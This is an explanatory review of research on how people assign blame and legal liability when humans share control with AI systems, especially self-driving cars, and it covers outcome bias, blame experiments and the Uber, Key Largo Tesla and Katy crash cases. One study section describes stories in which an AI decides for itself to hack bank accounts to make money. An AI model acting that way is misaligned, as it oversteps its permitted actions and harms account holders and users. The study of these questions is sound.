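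Kneer and Skoczeń tried three remedies that don't rely on people correcting themselves. Some participants estimated the risk before learning the outcome. Others read both possible endings and then learned which one had happened. A third group heard the expert's estimate of the prior risk. In separate experiments, participants judged a lucky and an unlucky person side by side. The table shows how much difference a bad outcome made, in standard deviations.

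| What participants did | Blame, flood | Blame, speeding car | Punishment, flood | Punishment, speeding car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged a single outcome, with no remedy | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Estimated the risk before learning the outcome | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Read both endings, then learned which had happened | 0.48 | not significant | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Heard an expert's estimate of the prior risk | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.12 |
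| Judged both people side by side | 0.49 | below 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Estimating the risk in advance was the weakest remedy. When the researchers combined the two stories, it did not significantly reduce the effect on negligence or blame. It is also impractical, because jurors and investigators nearly always know what happened before they start. (An estimate that someone else recorded before the outcome is a different matter, and closer to the expert's figure.)

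Considering both endings and hearing from an expert each reduced the effect of a bad outcome on judgments of probability, negligence and blame. Courts already use expert evidence, but relying on an expert's figure gives the expert a lot of power, and Kneer and Skoczeń want courts to choose experts carefully. More than half of the participants who read an expert's estimate that the chance of a flood was 5% still put it higher.

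Someone investigating a crash could use the side-by-side comparison without an expert's help. Suppose Jane accepted the AI's offer on Monday and arrived safely, then accepted the same offer in the same conditions on Tuesday and crashed. The investigator could rate both decisions together, and would need a reason other than the crash to rate them differently. No remedy removed the outcome's effect on punishment, which may be appropriate if people think punishment should reflect the harm.

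### When the result is evidence

So far this has treated any effect of the outcome as a mistake, but learning from results is often sensible. Suppose an investigator doesn't know whether an AI crashes on 1% or 5% of trips like Jane's, and considers the two equally likely. The estimated risk is then 3%. If the AI crashes, the probability that the higher figure is right becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = \frac{5}{6},$$

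and the estimated risk rises to about 4.3%. After a safe trip it would have dropped only slightly, to 2.96%. So two investigators who start with the same information and see different results ought to disagree about the risk. If instead they already knew from millions of trips that the rate was 2%, one more crash would tell them almost nothing.

Fischhoff accepted that his students might have been learning in this way, though he doubted it. The philosopher Hedden goes further in *Hindsight Bias Is Not a Bias* (2019). People are often unsure how strongly the evidence available beforehand pointed to a danger, so if the danger happens, Hedden argues, it can be rational to conclude that the evidence for it was stronger than they had thought.

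Kneer and Skoczeń reply that people who believed this would give different probabilities to a lucky and an unlucky farmer when judging them side by side. About 80% of participants gave the two farmers probabilities within five points of each other. But this comparison doesn't settle the matter, because a perfectly rational person would also give both farmers the same probability. The two farms are identical, so the fact that one flooded and the other didn't is equally relevant to both.

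Experiments that state the odds are more convincing evidence of outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's students knew that 8% of patients died from the operation, so one more death gave them no reason to change their minds. Participants in the replication who said that outcomes should not count still gave ratings that depended on them, which was inconsistent by their own standard. Some of what psychologists call hindsight bias may be reasonable learning, particularly when nobody has a good estimate of the risk, but people still show outcome bias when they already know the risk.

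A crash can be good evidence that the AI is worse than everyone thought, but that doesn't show that Jane was careless. As Kneer and Machery point out, both criminal law and most ethical theories define negligence by the risk as it appeared when the person acted. If everyone overestimated the AI, Jane had no reason to doubt it. The crash counts against her only to the extent that it suggests there were warning signs she could have noticed.

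Some researchers think outcomes affect blame mostly because people use them to make guesses about the person. Levy (2015), in *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*, argues that people evolved to treat harm as a sign of bad intentions or indifference, because those who do harm have good reason to hide their motives. On this view, we still feel that the unlucky driver deserves more blame even when we know both drivers had the same state of mind, but we should ignore that feeling because we have better evidence.

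Kneer and Machery tested what people infer by having 566 participants read about either Anna or Beth. Those who read about Anna were no more likely to say that she had known or believed an accident would happen. But they put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for Beth, and agreed more strongly that Anna should have seen the danger. So people seem to infer negligence rather than malice. Baron and Hershey accept that severe harm can be a fair clue to negligence when nobody knows what the person knew. It is a much poorer clue when a car has recorded what the driver could see and which warnings it gave.

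### Refused and ignored takeovers

None of these experiments involves a driver who ignores a takeover request or a pilot who declines to override an automatic system, but there are reasons to expect hindsight to be strong in such cases. Fischhoff's students also rated how relevant each fact in the story was. Those who read that the British had won gave the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 from those who read that the British had lost. Suppose a car's takeover requests have been false alarms nine times, and the driver ignores the tenth and crashes. By the same process, observers may come to see the tenth request as the one fact that mattered and the nine false alarms as background. If the driver had arrived safely, they might have thought it sensible to ignore a system that had given so many false alarms.

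If a driver takes over from the AI and prevents an accident, nobody sees that the takeover prevented it, and the driver may just look nervous. An observer who judges by results will therefore notice takeovers that go badly and give little credit for those that work.

Researchers could test this with existing methods. All participants would read that a driver ignored the same request from a system with the same record of false alarms, but some would learn that the driver crashed and others that the driver arrived safely. They would estimate how likely a crash had been with the human in control and with the AI in control, and say whether the driver should have responded. Giving half of them the system's true false-alarm rate would show whether a known probability protects drivers from blame as well as an expert's estimate protected Ms Russel.

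## Does sharing control with a machine raise or lower a person's blame?

Suppose Jane is supervising while her car drives itself, and it hits and kills a pedestrian because neither she nor the car reacts. Observers might blame her more than if she had been driving alone, because she had help and still failed to prevent the death, or less, because the car failed too. Researchers have found evidence for both, and some have found no difference. The findings differ partly because researchers compare people like Jane with different things: the machine itself, a person with a human partner, or a person who does the task alone.

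### When both drivers make a mistake

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked 786 Americans about cars with two drivers. The main driver steers, and the second driver monitors and steps in if the main driver makes a mistake. A car that a human steers and a machine monitors resembles Toyota's Guardian system, and one that a machine steers and a human monitors resembles Tesla's Autopilot. For comparison, the researchers also asked about imaginary cars with two human drivers or two machine drivers.

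Each participant read about one kind of car and two crashes that each killed a pedestrian. In one crash, the second driver swerved off a safe course into the pedestrian (a bad intervention). In the other, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver didn't swerve away (a missed intervention). Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined these ratings into one measure of blame.

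After a bad intervention, participants mainly blamed the driver who had swerved, whether human or machine. That driver received between 81 and 87 points of blame on average, and the other driver received between 16 and 22. After a missed intervention, when both drivers were at fault, blame depended on whether each driver was human or machine.

| Main driver and second driver | Blame for the main driver | Blame for the second driver |
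|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human and machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine and human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine and machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

Sharing control with a machine did not clearly raise or lower a person's blame. With a machine partner instead of a human one, a human main driver got about 4 points more blame and a human second driver about 1 point less, but chance could explain either difference. The machine's blame did clearly depend on its partner. A machine that was driving got 57 points when its partner was human, compared with an average of 68 for the machines in the all-machine car.

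Driving alone would not have spared Jane much blame either. In a second experiment, a person who failed to swerve got 75.7 points of blame when driving an ordinary car and 72.8 when a machine was monitoring. A person who failed to correct a machine's mistake got 70.2. Sharing control made a much larger difference to the machine's blame. A fully automated car got 75.6 points for failing to swerve, but the machine got only 59.5 when a human was supervising it and 48.5 when it was monitoring a human driver.

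In these stories, the second driver's mistake is a choice about who controls the car, because not swerving leaves the main driver in control. In the first experiment, participants blamed a human almost as much for leaving a machine in control (73) as for driving at the pedestrian (78), and they blamed a human who wrongly overrode the machine even more (87). They blamed a machine much more for wrongly overriding a human (84) than for failing to override one (53). This comparison is slightly uneven, since nobody else was at fault when the second driver wrongly took over. Still, a manufacturer that cared only about avoiding blame would have a reason to build a monitoring system that rarely intervened.

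*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) also includes two experiments that used realistic newspaper articles about cases where a human and a machine both failed to intervene. People again blamed the human more, but the gap shrank from about 17 points out of 100 in each of the first two experiments to 10.7 points among 375 people and only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The human got more blame in 33 of the 40 demographic groups the researchers compared, so the effect is probably real. But a 2.6-point gap is weak support for their worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers. The newspaper experiments also had no cars with two humans or two machines, so they can't show whether sharing control changed anyone's blame.

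*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two experiments, with 515 participants in total, about cars with a single driver, either human or machine. Participants blamed the machine more than the human for the same mistakes. So the leniency towards machines that Awad and Levine found seems to depend on a human being at fault too.

The machine's blame fell even further when the human drove and the machine monitored. That human had no duty to correct the machine, so a supervisor's responsibility for catching the machine's mistakes doesn't seem to explain why people blamed the machine less. Low expectations of machines don't explain it either, because participants rated the human and machine drivers as about equally competent.

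Meier and colleagues studied humans and machines that act independently, with neither supervising the other. Across three studies, 628 people judged cases from driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and the researchers found no sign that it mattered whether that party was the human or the machine. This agrees with the results for bad interventions, in which only one driver was at fault. The studies therefore disagree mostly about cases in which both parties have done something wrong.

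### Dividing responsibility with an AI colleague

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, argue that working with an AI increases a person's responsibility. They ran four experiments with 1,801 people in total, each using a story about a two-member team that processes loan applications at a bank. One member is a human employee, and the other is either a second human employee or an AI system. An internal investigation finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they can repay. Nothing in the story shows which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

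The employee's share of responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher when the partner was an AI. In one of the experiments, participants gave an employee 64 points with an AI partner and 55 with a human one. Others imagined being the employee, and gave themselves 56 points with an AI partner and 45 with a human one. The effect appeared both for a filing error that only caused overtime and for falsified financial records. Nyilasy and colleagues find it striking that people took on this extra responsibility, because people usually try to deflect blame.

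However, the slider can only measure shares. Moving it towards the employee also moves it away from the AI, so a higher score may mean that participants held the employee more responsible or that they held the AI less responsible. The ratings that Awad and colleagues collected show how much this matters. If their participants had divided blame in proportion to their ratings, the human's share would have been

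$$\frac{\text{human's rating}}{\text{human's rating} + \text{partner's rating}}.$$

For a human main driver, this share is 50% with a human partner and 59% with a machine. For a human second driver, it rises from 50% to 56%, even though that driver's own rating fell slightly. These increases of 9 and 6 percentage points are about as large as many that Nyilasy and colleagues found. Their results are therefore compatible with people blaming the employee as much as before and blaming the AI less than they would blame a colleague.

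The slider also left out the bank and the company that supplied the AI. A participant who thought software can't be responsible for anything and wanted to blame the supplier could only move the slider towards the employee. Shares of blame matter when an organisation decides whom to discipline, but it can usually consider more than two candidates.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the AI's share is lower because people see it as having little autonomy. In the experiment that measured this, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the employee's share increased. The researchers measured these beliefs but didn't vary the AI's autonomy, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. They also didn't register their hypotheses before collecting the data.

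### How much the AI decides

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* used stories, most of them about an AI that hacks into bank accounts, and varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one experiment, about 160 people rated the user and the AI on separate scales, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less.

| What happens | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
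|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides for itself to seek money and to hack accounts | 49 | 73 |

The user received 37 points less blame when the AI chose the method, but the user's own behaviour also changed, from ordering a crime to making an innocent request. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an autonomous AI reduces a person's blame. When the AI chose the goal as well as the method, the user's blame hardly changed. So the AI's autonomy may matter mainly because it determines whether the wrongdoing was the user's idea.

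In another experiment, the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts. The human got 94 points of blame, 20 more than an AI got for the same decision. The AI that made the innocent request got about 25, roughly half as much as a human who made it. This fits the view of Nyilasy and colleagues that people think a human is freer than an AI to act differently.

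The user's blame also depended on how many other parties the story mentioned. In the version where the AI chooses the method, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. In another experiment, they added a developer who had skipped the safety tests. Participants judged the user less harshly, even though this user had left the AI unsupervised, but their judgments of the AI barely changed. If the bank employee's slider had included the AI's supplier, the employee's share might have dropped too.

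An AI can reduce how responsible people hold a person, even when that person keeps control throughout. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), the driver always steers, and an AI assistant helps by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. After a crash, participants rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower on a 200-point scale if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant. When the driver avoided a crash, though, participants gave the active assistant about as much credit as the driver.

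The researchers repeated the crash story with a warning device that they did not describe as AI, and found no significant effect. They conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary tools. This conclusion is convincing for the device's own responsibility, which rose by 47 points when the device was an active AI and did not rise when it was an active ordinary tool. It is less convincing for the driver's responsibility, which fell by 28 points with an active AI and by 17 with an active ordinary tool. Both figures are uncertain enough that the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

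### Handing over the whole task

Jane gives up more control when she delegates a task completely and doesn't supervise it. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl studied this with 149 people at a German university, using real money. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether to use their own answers or a delegate's. About half were offered another participant as the delegate, and the rest were offered an algorithm programmed to do as well as the people in the room. The computer then picked one puzzle at random, and a third person received a bonus if the answer was correct.

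That third person could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (four euros), and chose an amount for each possible case before learning which one had occurred.

| Who solved the puzzle | Average change in pay after success | Average change in pay after failure |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker, who could have used a machine | +23.78 | +8.53 |
| The machine | +27.00 | +12.96 |
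| The decision-maker, who could have used another person | +20.28 | +7.29 |
| The other person | +20.94 | +8.26 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to a machine got 4.43 units more than people who had relied on their own work, a significant difference ($p = 0.041$). People who had delegated to another person got only 0.97 units more, which was not significant ($p = 0.559$). The researchers conclude that decision-makers can escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

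That doesn't follow from the two tests. One effect can be significant and another not significant when the two are not reliably different from each other. To support the conclusion, the researchers would have to test the difference between the two gains, which is 3.46 units. The reported $p$-values imply standard errors of about 2.1 for the machine and 1.7 for the human delegate, so the standard error of the difference is roughly

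$$\sqrt{2.1^2 + 1.7^2} \approx 2.7.$$

A difference of 3.46 is about 1.3 times as large as this, and a difference at least that big would occur by chance about one time in five. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people blame a user less for a machine's failure than for the user's own, but weak evidence that they blame the user less for a machine's failure than for a human delegate's.

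The averages were also positive in every case, so "escaping punishment" here means receiving a larger reward. The result of the puzzle mattered much more than who had solved it, a familiar pattern called outcome bias. Failure lowered the decision-maker's average reward by 13 to 15 units in every row of the table.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found that third parties rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a human. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) mentions both findings and describes the evidence on responsibility as unclear.

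Hüholt and Szech asked whether people prefer to hand moral decisions to an AI. In two experiments, 5,639 participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could also leave the choice to another participant or an AI. In the first experiment, 17% delegated to the AI when they could, compared with 6.75% who delegated to a person. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person.

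Feier, Gogoll and Uhl had found no significant difference of this kind: 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to the human. But that gap is about as wide as those Hüholt and Szech found, so it may have been real but too hard to detect with 149 people.

Hüholt and Szech think people delegate to AI partly to get rid of responsibility. In their second experiment, people who delegated felt less responsible than people who decided for themselves, by 0.76 points on a five-point scale when the delegate was human and by a further 0.24 when it was an AI. However, people who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more willing to delegate. Participants' explanations in the first experiment don't support the theory very well either. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision, and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to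 a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% gave the second.

The researchers suspect that people convince themselves that the AI is better so that they can delegate without feeling guilty. In support of this, participants who could delegate to an AI rated its abilities slightly higher when a real donation was at stake than when the choice was hypothetical (2.81 compared with 2.63 out of 5). The researchers randomly assigned people to real or hypothetical choices, so prior opinions about AI can't easily explain the difference.

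Feeling less responsible does not protect a person from other people's blame. A loan officer who lets an AI decide may feel relieved of responsibility, while coworkers still assign most of it to the officer, as participants in the study by Nyilasy and colleagues did.

### What explains the different results?

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Who made the mistake | Who put the machine in its role | Who judged, and how | Result for the person |
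|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Both drivers | Nobody in the story | Uninvolved readers, on separate scales | About the same blame as with a human partner |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Unclear | The employer | Readers, some imagining themselves in the team, on a shared slider | A larger share than with a human partner |
| *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* | The AI, or the AI and its user | Usually the user | Uninvolved readers, on separate scales | Less blame when the AI chose the crime |
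| Longin and colleagues | Unclear | Nobody in the story | Uninvolved readers, on separate scales | Less responsibility when an AI assistant was active |
| *Hiding Behind Machines* | The machine | The person being judged | The person whose bonus was at stake, with real money | Better treatment than for failing alone |

The person's own mistake seems to matter most. When Jane fails to react to a pedestrian, sharing control with a machine that also failed reduces her blame little or not at all. She gets much less blame when only the machine makes the mistake. In the bad interventions, the human main driver got only 19 points of blame when a machine swerved into the pedestrian, and 21 when another human did. Having a machine as the partner mainly changes how much blame the machine gets, which results in a larger share for the person in studies that measure shares of blame.

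Who chose the controller also matters. The manual mode experiments found that people blame a car's owner more for the AI's mistakes if the owner could have driven. This can be consistent with the lenient treatment of people who chose to delegate their puzzles, because Feier, Gogoll and Uhl gave everyone a choice and compared people who used the machine with people who relied on themselves. Having a choice could increase Jane's blame for a crash, while she would still get less blame for letting the car drive than for crashing it herself.

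It is hard to tell whether having something at stake, or having to use real money, makes people more lenient or harsher. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl's experiment is the only one in the table with either feature, and it has both. But its judges could lose only a small bonus, and they set the amounts without knowing whether they had lost it, so their situation was very different from that of someone who has lost a relative in a crash. Readers of a story may be harsher because their ratings have no consequences for anyone, or milder because they have nothing to lose.

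### Is the blame fair?

These experiments show whom people blame, but that may be the wrong party. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked whether observers consider how hard it is for a supervising driver to step in. They gave 250 people a story in which a car has driven itself well for a long time, meets a situation it doesn't recognise and prompts the driver to take over immediately. The driver doesn't, and the car crashes.

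The researchers varied what the driver had been doing. Some participants read that the driver had been paying full attention. Others read that the driver had chosen to look for a podcast or read the news, or that the driver's mind had wandered to dinner or holiday plans. Participants rated how aware the driver was, how able the driver was to take control, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

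Participants could see that distraction made it harder for the driver to take over. The researchers' estimates imply that it lowered the driver's rated ability to do so by about 23 points out of 100. But participants held a distracted driver about 10 points more responsible, and rated ability had no significant effect on responsibility. They also didn't shift any blame to the car or the manufacturer, whose ratings averaged 65 and 56 points below the driver's.

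Beckers and colleagues see this as a mismatch because they think a person's responsibility should match their ability to control the outcome. That principle is too simple for the driver who was reading the news, who, like the drunk driver, had impaired their own ability to react. Participants who blamed this driver more for being less able to react reasoned sensibly.

The daydreaming driver has a better excuse than the driver who chose to do something else, because people's minds tend to wander during monotonous tasks, and supervising a car that rarely makes mistakes is monotonous. Yet participants did not hold the daydreaming driver significantly less responsible. The attentive driver has the best excuse, having done everything the role required before the car demanded an immediate takeover, but participants still held that driver more responsible than the car or its manufacturer. They may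 have meant only that taking over is the driver's job, since the researchers deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense. If they meant that the driver deserved blame, it is hard to see what for, except perhaps using such a car at all.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash and absorbing the force. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the companies behind it. The term applies only when the blame is out of proportion to the operator's control, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who is at fault for not braking despite having plenty of time.

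By that standard, the missed interventions that Awad and colleagues described are not clear examples of a crumple zone, because the human in each story could have swerved and saved the pedestrian. But they show how a crumple zone could protect a company. Adding a human supervisor to a fully automated car lowered blame for the machine and its manufacturer by 16 points, although the machine had made the same mistake. A company could get this benefit from a supervisor who has no realistic chance of preventing a crash, if observers overlook this as readily as Beckers and colleagues' participants did.

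People who would supervise a machine may still hold the supervisor most responsible for a crash. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan. They described a self-driving ambulance whose crew doesn't need to touch the wheel or pedals, and asked who would be most responsible if it crashed. For ordinary driving, 21 people named the crew on board, eight named the driving system or its manufacturer, and five named the fire department. The answers for emergency driving were almost the same, even though respondents trusted the ambulance less in an emergency. Those who named the crew both times gave them about 85% of the responsibility.

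The survey was small and covered a single station, and its respondents may have been thinking of their professional duties rather than of blame. Some may have assumed that the crew would have to monitor the driving, although an ambulance crew may be busy treating a patient. One respondent would refuse to use automated driving if the driver might be held responsible for a crash while it was on.

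## How do courts and investigators treat the choice of who was in control?

If Jane lets her car drive itself and it injures someone, the victim can sue her for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. An American court would treat letting the car drive like any other act and decide whether a careful person in her position would have done it.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

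In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner must take a precaution if its burden $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ times the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L.$$

When the decision is about who drives, the precaution is to choose the other driver, who brings risks too. As in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame, the probability that counts is the difference between the two:

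$$B < (P_{AI} - P_{H}) \times L.$$

Suppose the AI has a 1 in 50,000 chance of crashing on a wet stretch of road, a crash would cost \$1 million, and driving the stretch herself would cost Jane \$4 in time and effort. (These figures are invented.)

| Jane's own chance of crashing | Expected loss avoided if she drives | Must she drive? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | \$10 | Yes |
| 1 in 60,000 | \$3.33 | No |
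| 1 in 25,000, because she is tired | −\$20 | No, and it would be careless to |

A court that looked only at the AI's risk would compare \$4 with \$20 and find her careless in all three cases.

Juries seldom have such numbers. They usually decide what a reasonable person would have done, and the harm must have been foreseeable to that person. For Jane, this depends on what she had learned about the AI from the manual, the car's warnings and earlier trips, and on whether she should have noticed that she was tired. Honestly overestimating her own driving ability is no defence. Hindsight bias can make the risk look more foreseeable than it was.

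The victim must then prove causation, usually by showing that the choice of who was in control more likely than not caused the harm. In the earlier example with invented crash rates, the human would have avoided 25% of the AI's crashes, so a victim who argued only that the human should have been driving would lose. That victim would win if the human's and the AI's failures were independent, because the human would then have avoided 95% of the AI's crashes.

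### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her and never predicted her path correctly. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but waited one second to respond, because Uber had added a delay to stop false alarms from causing hard braking. It sounded an alert to the operator, who had been looking at her phone, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

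She had switched the system on 19 minutes earlier, as her job required, and left it in control by not watching. Uber had made other decisions about control well before that night. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever the Uber system was driving.

Unusually, there are two estimates of how the crash might have gone differently. Tempe police calculated that an attentive operator could have stopped the car about 43 feet short of Herzberg. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, varying Herzberg's movements across 20 runs. The car missed her in 17 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Neither estimate covers the most obvious alternative, in which the same operator drove by hand all evening.

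The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. But the NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them, and doesn't decide who is liable. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

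The legal scholar Avery writes in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* that the AI "handed off control" to the operator at the last second, but she had only a fifth of a second, which is too little time for anyone to take control. If she was to blame, it was for not watching during the minutes before, much as a drunk driver is to blame for drinking.

### Tesla's share of a fatal crash

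The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash near Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62 mph while the car kept steering, so he and Autopilot each controlled part of the driving. About a minute before the crash, a dashboard message warned that the cruise control would not brake.

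McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, which is about 11 seconds at that speed.

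McGee chose to use Autopilot, but Tesla had made it easy for him. The manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let him switch it on elsewhere. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got round the lockouts by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. On his last trip, Autopilot had already locked him out once, and one more warning chime would have locked him out again.

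The simplest alternative was for McGee to drive without Autopilot, and nobody estimated how likely he would have been to crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone and crashed anyway, as other drivers had at the same junction. One of them, Mary Cummings, accepted that it would be speculative to say he would have left his phone alone. The other, Alan Moore, was more confident about a different alternative. He testified that if the car had braked or sounded an alarm when it detected the obstacles, there would have been time to avoid the crash or greatly reduce the speed of impact.

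Tesla argued that McGee was the only real cause, but Judge Beth Bloom sent the design claim to a jury. She held that an injury can have several causes, and that a jury could find from the evidence that a defect in Autopilot was more likely than not a substantial factor. The plaintiffs did not have to rule out that McGee would have reached for his phone in any car. Foreseeability counted against Tesla, because there was evidence that letting people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads encouraged them to rely on it where Tesla knew it was likely to fail.

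In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. CBT News reports that the jury awarded \$42.6 million in compensation and \$200 million in punitive damages, about \$243 million in total. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and in August 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla in the case, still listed the appeal as pending.

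The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the objections of the chamber and three other trade groups. The plaintiffs had said that the car lacked three safeguards. Geofencing would have stopped Autopilot from working on that road, and a camera would have checked that the driver was watching. Both would have restricted when Autopilot could be in control. The third safeguard, automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane, is about how Autopilot drove. Tesla's 33% share of the blame isn't broken down into how much was for letting Autopilot be in control and how much was for what it then did.

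The groups argue that none of the three was standard in 2019, that buyers would not have expected them, and that more automatic braking could cause collisions by stopping cars for hazards that aren't there. They also warn against using hindsight to call a design unsafe. Florida law does require courts to judge a product by what was known when it was made, but the plaintiffs pointed out that Cadillac's Super Cruise was already geofenced by then, so at least that safeguard was feasible. The groups also say that McGee "overrode every safety feature". Before the trial, however, both sides had agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree, though they disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

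One verdict shows little about how other juries will decide. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. McGee's was the first such case in which the victim was someone outside the car, who had not chosen Autopilot. Many cases never reach a jury. In September 2026, Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* reported that Tesla had settled, less than two months before the trial, with the family of a driver whose car hit a fire truck parked across a highway.

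### The override in Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 failed to turn at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* also calls the system Autopilot, but the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) identifies it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a different Tesla system. Tesla classes this system as level 2 despite its name, so the driver is fully responsible for the driving.

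The car's data indicate that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. So the driver first put the software in control and then took over the speed. If he had left the software alone, it would probably have slowed down and turned right, but the NTSB's preliminary findings include no simulation or other estimate of this.

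The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the crash, though The Next Web says it found that the driver was the cause. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) says only that the findings suggest the software was not to blame. If the driver was unconscious, his foot overrode the system without him deciding to. The Next Web reports that his phone contained a search for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which suggests a motive for speeding but doesn't show whether he was awake.

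Police had arrested the driver on a manslaughter charge by early July, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) reports that the victim's family has sued both him and Tesla. His override helps Tesla's defence, but McGee's case shows that an override doesn't necessarily end a lawsuit. McGee had also used the accelerator to override part of the system, though he never pressed it more than 20% of the way. A jury might still have to consider whether a car that can detect the end of the road should accelerate when the driver floors the pedal.

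### How judges and jurors assess machines

Experiments suggest that legal decision-makers treat self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 967 American trial judges descriptions of an accident caused by either a self-driving car or a human driver. Judges who assessed fault held the self-driving car more responsible for the same accident, and those who set compensation awarded more for the same injury when a self-driving car had caused it.

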